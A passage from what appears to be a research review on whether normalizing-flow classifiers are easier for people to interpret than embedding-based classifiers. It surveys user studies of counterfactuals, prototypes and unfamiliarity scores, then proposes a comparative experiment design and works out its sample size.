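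Counterfactuals have clearly helped people in at least one other setting. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), people understood the strategies of game-playing programs better when they saw edited game images, made by another kind of generator, than when they saw no counterfactuals. They weren't satisfied with the explanations, however, so asking them whether the images helped would have been misleading. Explanations can also seem more helpful than they are. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples seemed to make predictions easier to interpret but were associated with greater reliance on incorrect advice.

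Recent work continues to improve explanations for embedding-based models. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes each picture by at most 16 visual parts taken from a frozen DINOv2 encoder. A linear classifier using only this description reaches 83.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% for DINOv2 itself. In a study with 120 people, participants matched a DisParQ concept to the right region of a new picture 69% of the time, compared with 60% and 53% for two rival methods and 25% for guessing. *ProDG* (2026) tests generated prototypes, which resemble what a flow can offer. On ImageNet, its participants could distinguish an explanation based on the model's most strongly activated classes from one based on random classes more often than chance.

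These tasks show that people can recognise what a concept or prototype depicts, but not that they can work out what a model relies on, which is the harder question Sixt and colleagues asked.

### Warnings about unfamiliar pictures

No published study appears to have tested people using a flow's likelihoods, posterior heatmaps or latent-space plots. The nearest substitute is a study of ordinary medical classifiers, *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021). In it, Park, Awadalla and colleagues turned measures of how unfamiliar an input was into a "confidence score" from 0 to 100. One measure was the distance from the classifier's features to the nearest class Gaussian.

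In one study, 192 people saw simulated results for skin pictures, lung sounds and movement recordings, with and without the score. They trusted a result more when its score was high and less when it was low. The score had a smaller effect on whether they would base a medical decision on the result. Afterwards, they were moderately good at picking out the kinds of input that would score highly, and did best on pictures.

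People will evidently act on such a warning, so its accuracy matters. The distance measure separated skin pictures from photographs of faces with a detection score of 99.98%. But it scored only 58.2% on another collection of skin pictures, where the classifier's accuracy fell from 92.05% to 74.00%. A user would have received few useful warnings about pictures on which the classifier was less reliable.

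Park and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios were hypothetical, and they suggest assigning scores at random to measure how much people trust the number itself. This would be especially useful for flows, because showing the likelihood alone could reassure people about pictures that should worry them, such as house numbers given to a flow trained on CIFAR-10.

### A design that compares the models

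A study of whether flows are easier to interpret would have to vary the model and the display separately. Existing methods allow this because each display of a flow has a counterpart for an embedding-based classifier.

| Display | Flow classifier | Embedding-based classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted grid | Ordinary pictures sorted by output | The same |
| Counterfactuals | The classifier's own inverse | A search in the coordinates of a separate flow |
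| Heatmap | Difference between two class maps | Difference between two class activation maps |
| Unfamiliarity score | Likelihood of the picture | Distance from its features to the nearest class |

The flow should have one Gaussian per class, so that it classifies by comparing likelihoods. The flow and the embedding-based classifier should train on the same images, with the same planted biases, and reach the same accuracy. Because two equally accurate models can rely on different features, the experimenters would also have to change each attribute separately, as Sixt and colleagues did, and choose models that respond to the attributes to a similar degree. A third model, with the flow's architecture but no density term in its loss, would help separate the effect of density training from that of invertibility.

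The pictures should include an attribute that differs between the classes but that the models ignore. This would expose explanations that describe the data instead of the classifier. The shape attribute in Two4Two couldn't do this because the model used it. Participants should describe what they think matters before they see a list of attributes, and then predict each model's output on new pictures without help. Asking whether they would deploy the model is less useful, because Sixt and colleagues found in pilot studies that people approved a model even when they knew it was biased.

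To test the unfamiliarity scores, a study would need to show participants pictures that fit both classes, pictures that fit neither, and pictures whose likelihoods are misleading, such as plain images of unfamiliar objects. Participants should see some pictures with only the class probabilities, to show whether adding the unfamiliarity score improves their judgement. Whoever screens the written answers shouldn't know which model or display each person saw, since uneven exclusions could easily create or hide a small difference.

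Comparing the two classifiers means testing whether a display improves understanding more for the flow than for the other classifier, which takes many people. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, which is typical of HIVE. With two models and two displays, an experiment would need about 196 people in each of the four groups, or 784 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in improvement at the usual 5% significance level. The Two4Two study had 59 to 71 people per group after exclusions. Sixt and colleagues estimated that comparing one display with their baseline would cost about £1,400. If that covers two groups of 80, as in their own study, the 784-person experiment would cost roughly £7,000.
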